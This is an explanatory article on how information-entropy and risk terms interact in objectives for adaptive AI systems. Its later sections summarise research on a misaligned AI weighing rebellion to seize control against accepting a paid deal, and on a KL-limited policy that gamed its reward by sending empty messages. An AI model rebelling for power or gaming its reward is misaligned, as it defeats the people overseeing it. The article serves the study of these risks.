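# Trade-offs between information entropy and risk in objectives for adaptive AI systems

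## Entropy, risk and adaptive systems: the basic quantities

Many AI systems choose what to do, or what to learn next, by maximising a number called an objective. Some objectives contain one part that scores uncertainty and another that scores loss or harm. For example, a warehouse robot's objective might reward observations that tell it more about its surroundings and penalise actions likely to end in a collision. The uncertainty part is usually an entropy, a quantity from information theory, or the reduction in entropy from an observation. The other part is called risk, a word with several technical meanings. The two parts can conflict because gathering information often requires actions that could cause loss or harm.

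The conflict is sharpest in adaptive systems, which change their beliefs (the probabilities they assign to things they cannot observe directly), parameters or behaviour in response to data they meet after deployment. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (*Article 3*). *Recital 12* ties that phrase to self-learning that lets a system change while in use. Engineers often use the word more broadly, so that a robot that only revises the probability that its wheel is loose is also adapting, even if its trained parameters stay fixed. A coding model from the software company Cursor adapts much more deeply. The company turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version into reward signals and uses them to adjust all the model's weights, producing a new version about every five hours.

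### Entropy and its relatives

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced it to the study of messages and channels, but the definition needs only a list of probabilities. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log p, which is near zero for an almost certain outcome and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise:

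H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; a bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of 0.152 bits and tails has a surprise of 3.322 bits. The entropy is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.469 bits.

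Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

Suppose a robot's wheel is loose with probability 0.5, so that the state of the wheel has an entropy of 1 bit. The robot can run a test that gives the right reading 90% of the time, whether the wheel is loose or sound. After either reading one state has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the information gain, also known as mutual information:

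I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

According to *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014), mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it reaches its maximum, H(Y), when X completely determines Y, since H(Y|X) is then zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence of one probability distribution from another is zero only when the two are equal. The divergence of a 90/10 belief from a 50/50 belief is 0.531 bits, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.737 bits. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the posterior (the belief after an observation) from the prior (the belief before it).

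That average can include readings that raise entropy. If the wheel has only a 0.1 probability of being loose and the same test reads "loose", the probability rises to 0.5 and the entropy from 0.469 bits to 1. The reading is informative but leaves the robot less certain. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) notes that an observation can provide information and increase uncertainty at once, and that information gain and entropy reduction agree only in expectation. Here the KL divergence of posterior from prior is 0.737 bits, while entropy rises by 0.531 bits. The "loose" reading comes up 18% of the time, the "sound" reading cuts entropy to 0.095 bits, and the average gain over both is 0.211 bits. A system rewarded for each actual drop in entropy would therefore lose reward for a useful alarm.

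For a continuous variable such as position, an integral over the probability density f replaces the sum:

h(X) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

This is differential entropy. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. A position spread evenly over half a metre, for example, has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Differential entropy also depends on the units. If the robot's position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, its differential entropy is −1.27 bits in metres and 8.69 bits in millimetres. Zero therefore no longer means certainty, and a rule such as "move only when entropy is below 2 bits" is meaningless unless it specifies the unit of length. Changing the unit adds the same constant to every option's entropy, so the ranking of options stays the same, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter it. Mutual information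 and KL divergence avoid these problems because the offsets cancel. This is a practical reason to base objectives on information gain when a system mixes metres, seconds and degrees.

### Three meanings of risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk" that are common across disciplines and adds more from economics. Three of them matter most for AI objectives.

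In statistics and machine learning, risk usually means expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in each possible outcome weighted by their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many fields. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) reserves the word for the *lowest* expected loss a decision maker can achieve with given knowledge. Under this definition, a single action has an expected loss but not a risk, because risk is a property of the decision problem and what the decision maker knows about it.

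Investors more often mean by risk the spread of the result. Harry Markowitz's portfolio analysis of 1952 used the standard deviation, and in 1970 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed that risk grows whenever probability moves from the centre of a distribution to its tails while the mean stays the same. Tail measures are closely related but cover only the bad outcomes. One example is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

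Safety engineers may instead choose one harm, such as the robot striking a person, and call its probability the risk. The AI Act's definition lies between this and expected loss. The European Commission's text defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no rule for combining them. Multiplying the two gives expected loss, but limiting the probability of harm at each level of severity would also fit the definition.

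Entropy differs from all of these because it depends only on the probabilities, not on what is at stake. An even chance of a scratched bumper and an even chance of a death both have an entropy of 1 bit. As *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* points out, two lotteries can also have the same expected utility but very different entropies.

### What a test is worth

The loose wheel example shows how much the amount of information in bits can differ from its value. Driving causes a loss of 20, in the operator's units, if the wheel is loose and no loss if it is sound. Stopping for a repair causes a loss of 5 in either case. If the probability that the wheel is loose is 0.5, the expected loss from driving is 10, so the robot should stop and accept the certain loss of 5.

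The robot now runs the 90% test. If the reading is "loose", driving has an expected loss of 18, so the robot stops and takes a loss of 5. If the reading is "sound", driving has an expected loss of only 2, so the robot drives. The two readings are equally likely, so the expected loss with the test is 3.5, which is 1.5 lower than without it. Decision analysts call this reduction the expected value of sample information.

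| Test | Information gain (bits) | Expected loss with the test | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, 100% accurate | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wheel, 90% accurate | 0.531 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Wheel, 70% accurate | 0.119 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Wheel, 90% accurate, but the test adds an expected loss of 2 | 0.531 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Irrelevant question, 90% accurate | 0.531 | 5.0 | 0 |

The irrelevant question could be whether an unopened crate across the hall holds red or blue paint, each with probability 0.5. A 90% accurate test of the paint color yields as many bits as the 90% test of the wheel, but no answer changes what the robot should do. A relevant test can also be useless if it is too inaccurate. After a "sound" reading from a 70% test of the wheel, the wheel is still loose with probability 0.3 and driving has an expected loss of 6, so the robot stops whatever the reading. The test lowers expected loss only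 if its accuracy is above 75%. If the 90% wheel test is itself hazardous (perhaps a hard swerve to see whether the wheel wobbles) and adds an expected loss of 2, the robot should stop without testing.

Even the claim that the safe version of the test reduces risk depends on how risk is defined. Without the test, the robot always stops and loses 5. With it, the robot loses 5 half the time, nothing 45% of the time and 20 in the remaining 5%. The test lowers expected loss from 5 to 3.5, but it raises the standard deviation of the loss from zero to 4.5, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from 5 to 20, and the probability of driving on a loose wheel from zero to 5%. An engineer who defines risk as expected loss would install the test, while one who defines it as the probability of driving on a loose wheel would leave it out.

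Early work in the field already distinguished between the amount of information in an observation, measured in bits, and its value for a decision. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's measure to compare experiments and applied it to design problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in statistics, and Ronald Howard in engineering, instead valued an observation by how much it improves a decision. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, combined both approaches in one framework. He allowed any suitable function of the probabilities to measure uncertainty, defined information as the expected reduction in that measure, and held that where the actions and losses are known, the function should presumably be derived from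 the losses. In the wheel example, if p is the probability that the wheel is loose, this function is the smaller of 20p and 5. It is flat from p = 0.25 upwards, so an observation that raises the robot's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.9 has no value for the decision, although it removes more than half a bit of entropy.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a converse result by Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica, which shows that any concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty matches some decision problem. Observations never raise a concave measure on average. Shannon entropy meets both conditions, so measuring information in bits means valuing it for one particular decision, which may not be the one the robot faces.

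One reason to measure information gain in bits, rather than by its effect on losses, is that the losses are often unknown. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) observes that explicit utilities are hard to write down in disease surveillance, because it is not always clear in advance how information will improve health. Another reason is that a system in long use will face decisions its designers did not list. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that free information never has negative value in any decision problem for a decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then acts optimally. The values for separate decisions add up, so a further decision that depends on the same fact can raise the fact's value but never lower it. Information gain is therefore a reasonable proxy for future usefulness when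 the system asks questions that bear on its later work, and a poor one when it spends its time on irrelevant facts.

The guarantee also fails when a system reacts to what it sees without working out what that implies. In Xu's driving example, a truck in the next lane brakes, and a car considers moving into the gap this opens. A vehicle hidden behind the truck moves into the same gap only 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes, because that move is often why the truck brakes. A car that ignores the truck stays in its lane and has zero loss. A car that notices the braking but still uses the 15% figure changes lanes, and its expected loss over all situations is 0.02, slightly worse than if it had ignored the truck. If it had used the 60% figure, it would have stayed in its lane.

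### An objective with both terms

A generic objective for a system that values both information and safety is

J = task reward + α × information gain − λ × risk

where α sets how much reward one bit is worth and λ sets how heavily risk counts. Most objectives of this family are variations on the formula: they drop a term, change a sign or use a different entropy. The choice of α and λ is a difficult problem of its own, but the wheel already shows what can go wrong. Take the hazardous test, with no task reward and both weights at 1. Stopping at once scores −5. Testing first scores 0.531 − 5.5, or about −4.97, so the objective favours a test that is not worth running. The benefit of knowing about the wheel was already in the lower expected loss, and the bonus paid for it a second time.

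*Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) uses an objective close to this form. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. The paper's reward is the expected task reward minus a weight times the uncertainty of the agent's beliefs. It has no separate risk term, so any harm has to be included in the task reward.

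They penalise remaining uncertainty rather than reward information gain, a choice that matters when a system's actions disturb what it is trying to measure. Suppose a robot's position is uncertain by 3 bits. A fast move would raise that to 5 bits and a slow one to 4, and after either move a sensor supplies 1 bit. The fast move leaves 4 bits of uncertainty and the slow one 3, so a penalty on remaining entropy favours the slow move. Information gain counts only the 1 bit the sensor supplies in each case, so it favours neither. Lauri and colleagues conclude that information gain favours the fast move. Under their own definition, this would be true if the sensor left equal uncertainty after both moves, but not if it supplied equal information. With equal final uncertainty, a robot could increase its information gain by first becoming less certain of its position. In their example, "risky" means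 likely to leave the robot unsure where it is, and does not refer to any loss.

The entropy in their objective is the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Other objectives use the entropy of something else, and designers have reasons to raise or lower it.

| Entropy of | For example | A reason to minimise it | A reason to maximise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The probability that the wheel is loose | To find out the state of the world | To avoid certainty that the data do not support |
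| Outcomes | Where the robot will be in an hour | Predictable behaviour | Visits to a wide range of situations |
| Actions | The robot's next move, given its camera image | Steady, repeatable behaviour | Continued trial of alternatives |
| Outputs | A classifier's probabilities over labels | Decisive answers on data without labels | Less overconfidence, more varied answers |
| Hidden states | The activations in one layer of a neural network | Less irrelevant detail in the network's representation | Representations that stay distinct from one another |

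These entropies can move in opposite directions within one system. A robot, for example, may vary its actions to make its beliefs more certain. Confusing the entropy of outputs with the entropy of beliefs causes more trouble, because a system can lower its output entropy without learning anything. A classifier that gives "loose" a probability of 0.6 and "sound" 0.4 has an output entropy of 0.97 bits. Multiplying its internal scores by ten changes the probabilities to 0.983 and 0.017 and lowers the entropy to 0.12 bits. The classifier still picks "loose", and it is right exactly as often as before. The drop of 0.85 bits is larger than the reduction from the 90% test, even though the classifier has no new evidence about the wheel.

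## How entropy and risk are mathematically connected

Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it cannot determine expected loss by itself. The two become connected when the definition of entropy includes a loss function, or when a KL divergence limits how far a set of probabilities can move. In the first case, entropy describes beliefs, and "risk" means how much an agent's loss varies with what turns out to be true. In the second, the KL divergence can express pessimism about outcomes or restrain a system's choice of actions, and "risk" means expected loss, with extra weight on the worst cases if the formula is pessimistic.

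### The risk in a belief

In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic treats a credence, or degree of belief, as a bet with accuracy at stake. A scoring rule sets the terms by giving a credence of p the penalty s₁(p) if the proposition is true and s₀(p) if it is false. Under the Brier score, a common choice, these penalties are (1 − p)² and p². A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.25 either way. Babic calls 0.5 the risk-free credence, by analogy with insurance, since the forecaster gets a mediocre result but knows it in advance.

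The risk of any other credence is the area between the two penalty curves, measured from the risk-free credence p* to p:

R(p) = ∫ |s₁(t) − s₀(t)| dt, between p* and p

For the Brier score, the gap between the curves is |2t − 1|, so the risk is (p − 1/2)², which is 0.09 at p = 0.8.

Entropy comes in through the penalty that the forecaster expects. Someone with credence p expects

H(p) = p s₁(p) + (1 − p) s₀(p)

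and this is the generalised entropy of the belief. If the penalties are −log p and −log(1 − p), it is Shannon entropy. For the Brier score it is p(1 − p), or 0.16 at p = 0.8. The risk of 0.09 and the entropy of 0.16 add up to 0.25, and they do so at every other credence as well. Babic proves the general result:

Risk + Entropy = k

where k is the highest value the entropy can take. The theorem covers every strictly proper scoring rule with a smooth entropy curve. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise the expected penalty only by reporting the credence he or she really has.

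The proof uses a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. For any such rule, s₁ = H + (1 − p)H′ and s₀ = H − pH′, where H′ is the slope of the entropy curve. Subtracting s₀ from s₁ shows that the gap between the penalties is H′. The gap is zero at the risk-free credence p*, so the entropy curve peaks there. The area under the slope between p* and p is therefore the drop in entropy, H(p*) − H(p).

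The equation is easy to misread because generalised entropy is an expected loss, which is the most common technical meaning of "risk". Babic uses "risk" for a kind of spread instead. The lower the loss an agent expects, the more its actual loss depends on being right. For example, when the probability that the robot's wheel is loose is 0.5, the robot stops and loses 5 in either case. When the probability is 0.1, it drives and expects to lose 2, but will lose either nothing or 20. Accumulating that gap of 20 from the switching point of 0.25 down to 0.1 gives a risk of 3, and 3 + 2 = 5. The robot's loss curve has a corner and a flat stretch, which Babic's conditions exclude, but the sum still holds.

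Babic's spread also differs from a standard deviation. An agent that is certain of something expects no variation in its penalty, but its epistemic risk is at the maximum, because the measure does not discount the gap by the agent's own probability of being wrong. It therefore measures exposure to overconfidence. Minimising this risk would be a poor objective for a system's whole life, because the system would never learn anything. Under the logarithmic score, for example, moving from a belief of 0.5 to one of 0.9 adds 0.531 bits of risk, which is exactly the information gain of the 90% wheel test. Babic applies the idea to the choice of a prior, before any evidence has come in, and leaves the risk of updating to other work.

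### Unequal costs of error

The Brier score penalizes errors in both directions equally, but in many real tasks one kind of error is worse than the other. Babic gives the example of a weather forecaster who considers missing a nearby tornado worse than raising a false alarm. He represents this attitude with a score that the philosopher James Joyce had discussed, with s₁ = (1 − p)³ and s₀ = (p²/2)(3 − 2p). The penalty is 1 for ruling out a tornado that is there and 0.5 for being certain of one that is not.

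The two penalties are now equal at a credence of 0.42, where each is 0.19, and the entropy, p(1 − p)(2 − p)/2, peaks at the same point. Lowering the credence by 0.2 from there adds 0.039 of risk and raising it by 0.2 adds 0.031, so a shift towards a miss counts as riskier than an equal shift the other way.

Oddly, this forecaster's risk-free credence leans slightly against the tornado, because a credence of 0.5 is penalized less if there is a tornado (0.125) than if there is not (0.25). A miss is penalized more than an equally large false alarm only when the credence is more than 0.75 away from the truth. A designer who wants a cautious prior has to look at the whole penalty curve, because its end points can suggest the wrong direction.

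The choice of score therefore determines what counts as a neutral starting belief. Laplace's principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities when no evidence favours any outcome, and E. T. Jaynes extended it into a general rule of choosing the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy. According to Babic, this rule combines a commitment to take as little epistemic risk as possible with a commitment to count all errors as equally bad. Someone who accepts only the first gets a different principle of indifference for each score. If an entropy function peaked at 0.9, then 0.9 would be the neutral credence even without any data. An engineer who adds Shannon entropy to an objective to keep a system's beliefs cautious has therefore taken a position on how bad different errors are, perhaps without noticing.

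Babic also treats entropy and risk as distinct concepts. On his account, the risk-free credence carries no risk because its penalty is the same whatever the truth is, and it also maximises entropy because the scores are strictly proper. With other scores, a forecaster can remove the variation in the penalty without maximising entropy, and the duality no longer applies.

### Pessimism about outcomes

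Financial mathematics connects entropy to the losses themselves. The entropic risk measure is

ρ(L) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)]

where L is the loss and θ, a positive number, sets the degree of risk aversion. The exponential magnifies large losses before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of loss. For a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, and no loss otherwise, the expected loss is 1. With θ = 0.1 the average of the exponentials is 1.172, and the entropic risk comes to 1.59. With θ = 0.5 it is 5.51. As θ approaches zero the measure approaches the expected loss, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case, 10. For small θ it is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance.

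No entropy is visible in this formula, but it appears in an equivalent one, known as the dual form:

ρ(L) = max over Q of { E_Q[L] − (1/θ) D(Q‖P) }

Here P is the forecast of what will happen and Q is a rival forecast. One can picture an opponent who replaces P with the Q that maximizes the expected loss minus a penalty of 1/θ for every nat of KL divergence from P (also called relative entropy, hence the name of the measure). The opponent's best choice, Q*, multiplies each outcome's probability under P by exp(θL) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any Q, the expression in braces equals ρ(L) − (1/θ) D(Q‖Q*). Since KL divergence is never negative, the expression is largest when Q equals Q*.

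| θ | Probability of the loss under Q* | Expected loss under Q* | Charge for divergence | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.32 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 9.43 | 3.92 | 5.51 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 10.00 | Near 0 | 10.00 |

The dual form gives a reason to use entropic risk in a system that will keep operating after its environment changes. A forecast that was accurate in training may later be wrong, and a system that minimises entropic risk accounts for all the alternative forecasts, discounting them more the further they are from the original.

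Entropic risk does not increase in proportion to losses. At θ = 0.1, doubling the loss from 10 to 20 roughly triples the entropic risk, from 1.59 to 4.94. For the same reason, θ has units, and a value chosen for losses in dollars is wrong for losses in cents.

Risk aversion of this kind can also make information less useful. After a "sound" reading from the 90% test, the wheel is still loose with probability 0.1, so driving carries a 0.1 probability of losing 20. At θ = 0.1 the entropic risk of driving is 4.94, just below the certain loss of 5 from stopping. At θ = 0.11 it is 5.36, so the robot stops whatever the reading, and the test is worth nothing to it, although it was worth 1.5 to a robot minimising expected loss.

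### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Economists know the same formula from the study of preferences. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) assigns an amount of money x the utility −exp(−αx), where α measures how strongly it avoids risk. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble X, the sure amount it considers equally good, is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]. This is the negative of the entropic risk measure for the loss −X, with θ = α. In an example from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar, compared with an average payout of $50.

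In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that companies train AI systems to have roughly these preferences over money, computing power and other resources. The aim is to limit the damage from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such a system believes that a rebellion would have a 50% chance of giving it control of the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. CARA utility, however, has a ceiling. If that ceiling is set at 1, a successful rebellion is worth 1 and w dollars are worth 1 − exp(−0.01w), so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth 0.5. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth slightly more, so the system would cooperate for a promised $394 even if it suspected a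 49% chance that people would break the promise.

Too much risk aversion can make a system less safe. If its risk-aversion parameter α exceeds about 0.07, a system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than do honest work for a 51% chance of $394. There is more room to lower α. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the necessary offer to $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill still consider affordable for a very capable system.

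Proponents of constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) favour it over other forms of risk aversion partly because it is easy to train. CARA utility is exponential, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so independent gains and losses elsewhere cancel out of any comparison between two gambles. A trainer can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing what the system already owns or expects to receive. Apart from risk-neutral agents, only CARA agents have this property.

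The proposal depends on the system assigning a higher probability to being paid than to rebelling successfully. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may not hold for extremely powerful systems, and they recommend making deals with weaker ones first. They warn that a risk-averse system might refuse instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe, so they advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare. The largest uncertainty is whether risk aversion will generalise, since developers can train a system on small gambles but not on real opportunities to take over the world.

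Dhoot and colleagues tested part of this on four open-weight models, two Qwen and two Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote short "constitutions" of first-person statements, such as a statement that money has steeply diminishing value for the speaker, and trained each model to respond as it would with the constitution in its prompt. The training situations were open-ended, while the main test offered menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. When the researchers changed the test format, for example by removing the menu or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best-trained Qwen models chose the CARA option an average of 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original menus. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

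These models' risk aversion was not always well calibrated. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the gamble was only slightly better than the safe option. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. Dhoot and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues had earlier found partial generalisation from low stakes to astronomically high ones. All of this evidence comes from choices between hypothetical gambles, and a model that chooses cautiously in them might act differently when it has real resources to gain.

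One of the test questions shows how severe α = 0.01 becomes as the stakes rise. The model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing everything and an 86% chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing everything and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. The second is better by about $665,000 on average, but a CARA agent with this α chooses the first. The certainty equivalents are losses of about $69,803 and $69,849, so the agent regards both gambles as nearly as bad as losing everything for sure. At this scale it minimises the probability of the worst outcome, which is the safety engineer's probability of harm. For gambles of a few dollars, the same formula with the same α stays close to expected loss.

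### Staying close to a default policy

Changing a sign in the dual form turns pessimism about outcomes into caution about actions. Let π₀ be a default policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system would normally take each action, and let π be a new policy. The system chooses π to minimise

E_π[L] + (1/β) D(π‖π₀)

The solution has the same exponential form as the opponent's forecast, but with a minus sign:

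π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(−βL(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(−βL(a)) over all actions. The lowest achievable value is −(1/β) ln Z, which is the entropic risk formula with θ = −β. The imaginary opponent shifted probability towards large losses, and here the system shifts its own probability away from them.

Suppose the default policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.1, causing a loss of 10, and otherwise takes a harmless one. With β = 0.1 the new policy takes the harmful action 3.9% of the time, and with β = 0.5 less than 0.1% of the time. A small β keeps the new policy close to the default even when the default causes large losses. If the default gives every action the same probability, penalising KL divergence from it amounts to rewarding entropy, because the divergence falls as the entropy of the actions rises. Other objectives measure divergence from a distribution of preferred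 *outcomes*. In active inference, a theory of perception and action, this divergence is called risk.

Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write the objective as expected utility minus (1/β) times the KL divergence from a default distribution. Changing the single parameter β covers three cases. When β is very large and positive, the value of the decision problem is the best available utility, as if the agent chose freely. When β is near zero, the value is the average utility under the default, as if chance decided. When β is very large and negative, it is the worst utility, as if an enemy chose.

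They also describe the penalty as a model of bounded rationality, an account that dates from work by Ortega and Daniel Braun in 2013. On this reading, the default is what an agent would do without deliberating, and moving from it to better actions requires information. The agent tries to maximise utility without planning around this requirement, but it runs out of time or computing power and so behaves as if it had maximised the penalised objective. A high β represents an agent with plenty of resources.

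Ortega and Lee's main result is that maximising the penalised utility, even in this optimistic version, is equivalent to playing a game against an adversary. The adversary can add losses to the agent's actions, but its own penalty rises exponentially with the amount it adds. It adds most to the actions whose probability the agent has raised furthest above the default, until all actions are equally attractive. In the example with β = 0.5, the harmless and harmful actions both have a total loss of 0.21, including the penalty for departing from the default. The solution is random because a fixed choice would be easier for the adversary to exploit.

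### When the default is an imitation

Developers also often use closeness to a default policy as a safeguard when they train language models by reinforcement learning, with the original text-predicting model as the default. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A reward function rarely matches what its designers want, and policies that score extremely well on a flawed reward are often bad. If the designers trust the default, limiting KL divergence from it stops the system from straying far in search of reward.

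KL divergence suits this purpose because it is sensitive to ratios between probabilities. Making an action certain gives a divergence of 0.69 nats if the default takes it half the time, and 13.8 nats if the default takes it one time in a million. If the default never takes the action, any finite limit on the divergence rules it out. Total variation distance, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, lacks this sensitivity to ratios. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even if the default is perfectly trustworthy.

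In practice, however, the default is usually a model that has learned to imitate trusted people. A good imitator has a low KL divergence *from the people to the imitator*, so it seldom rules out what they do, but it can still give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, the divergence from the policy to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite.

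The central theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave identically until something unprecedented happens, then start to maximise the reward. If the variant takes Δ more bits to write down, the imitator must assign it at least 2^−Δ times the original's probability, because no data from before the event can distinguish the two. A system can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at most about Δ bits over its whole lifetime. If Δ is 20 bits, or about 13.9 nats, the variant needs only about a millionth of the original's probability, and a KL limit of 14 nats would be too loose to prevent the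 switch.

More training data hardly helps. Unprecedented events become harder to describe as the data grows, because the simple ones have already happened, but the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is especially troubling for adaptive systems, which are meant for conditions that nobody anticipated. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

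No one can build the ideal imitator, so the researchers looked for the same weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a second system, which started from Mixtral's predictions, learned to write a teacher's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the second system received that score as its reward. The researchers capped the total KL divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

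With 20 nats of divergence from the original Mixtral model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The replies were also empty, and the sentiment model rated them as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5 each. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty lines Mixtral predicted more of them, and continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with less success. A language model comparing the transcripts rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

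A budget of 10 nats is enough for a system to always produce a pattern that the default produces in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer an anxious student with repeated silence, so the system had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggested. The average divergence per word can obscure this shift, because it falls when the same total budget is spread over a longer conversation. In longer conversations, empty replies were just as common under the 10-nat limit and more common under the 20-nat limit.

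The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the argument predicts, the system exploited silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out. But the theorem is alarming because a behaviour can be simple *because* it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The harm was also limited to the system being an unhelpful teacher. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the system had not learned to get much reward. The result is good evidence that a small KL divergence from an imitator does not guarantee humanlike behaviour, but weak evidence about how badly a capable system would behave under such a limit.

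As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any hypothesis assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the true description of the people, which is very likely with suitable settings, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Requests for help also become rarer over time. But the method is too demanding to compute exactly, and no one had a practical approximation when the paper appeared.

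### Low-entropy beliefs and low-entropy actions

Babic counts low-entropy beliefs as risky, but *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) seems to take the opposite view, since it describes an agent that minimises entropy as risk-averse. The agent has an estimated cost for each action, and because these estimates may change, it sometimes tries actions that look inferior. It sets an acceptable average cost, then chooses the probabilities of its actions so that a higher-cost action is never more probable than a lower-cost one. A risk-averse agent chooses the lowest-entropy probabilities that meet these conditions, and a risk-seeking agent chooses the highest-entropy ones.

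Allahverdyan and colleagues define risk through dominance. One plan dominates another, and is less risky, if it gives at least as much total probability to the best action, to the best two, to the best three and so on, and more in at least one case. The less risky plan in this sense also has lower entropy. Dominance leaves many pairs of plans unranked, so they use entropy to complete the ranking. In their own problem, entropy must provide the whole ranking, because their agent compares only plans with the same average cost, and a plan that dominates another always has a lower average cost.

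The difference shows up with three actions that cost 0, 0.5 and 1, and an accepted average cost of 0.05:

| Plan | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | Entropy of actions (bits) | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Best two actions only | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Highest entropy | 90.8% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

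The lowest-entropy plan is ε-greedy, a standard reinforcement learning method that takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The highest-entropy plan follows the exponential formula from the previous sections, with equal default probabilities. Here the agent labelled risk-averse takes the worst action about four times as often as the risk-seeking one, and its costs vary more. Allahverdyan and colleagues note this extra weight on costly actions and regard it as useful for exploration. But if the worst action could injure someone, few safety engineers would consider the risk-averse agent's plan the more cautious of the two.

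The paper also argues that the objection that entropy ignores the size of the stakes does not affect its result, because it only compares plans with the same set of costs. This is correct, but it also means that the result does not cover an agent whose choices change what is at stake.

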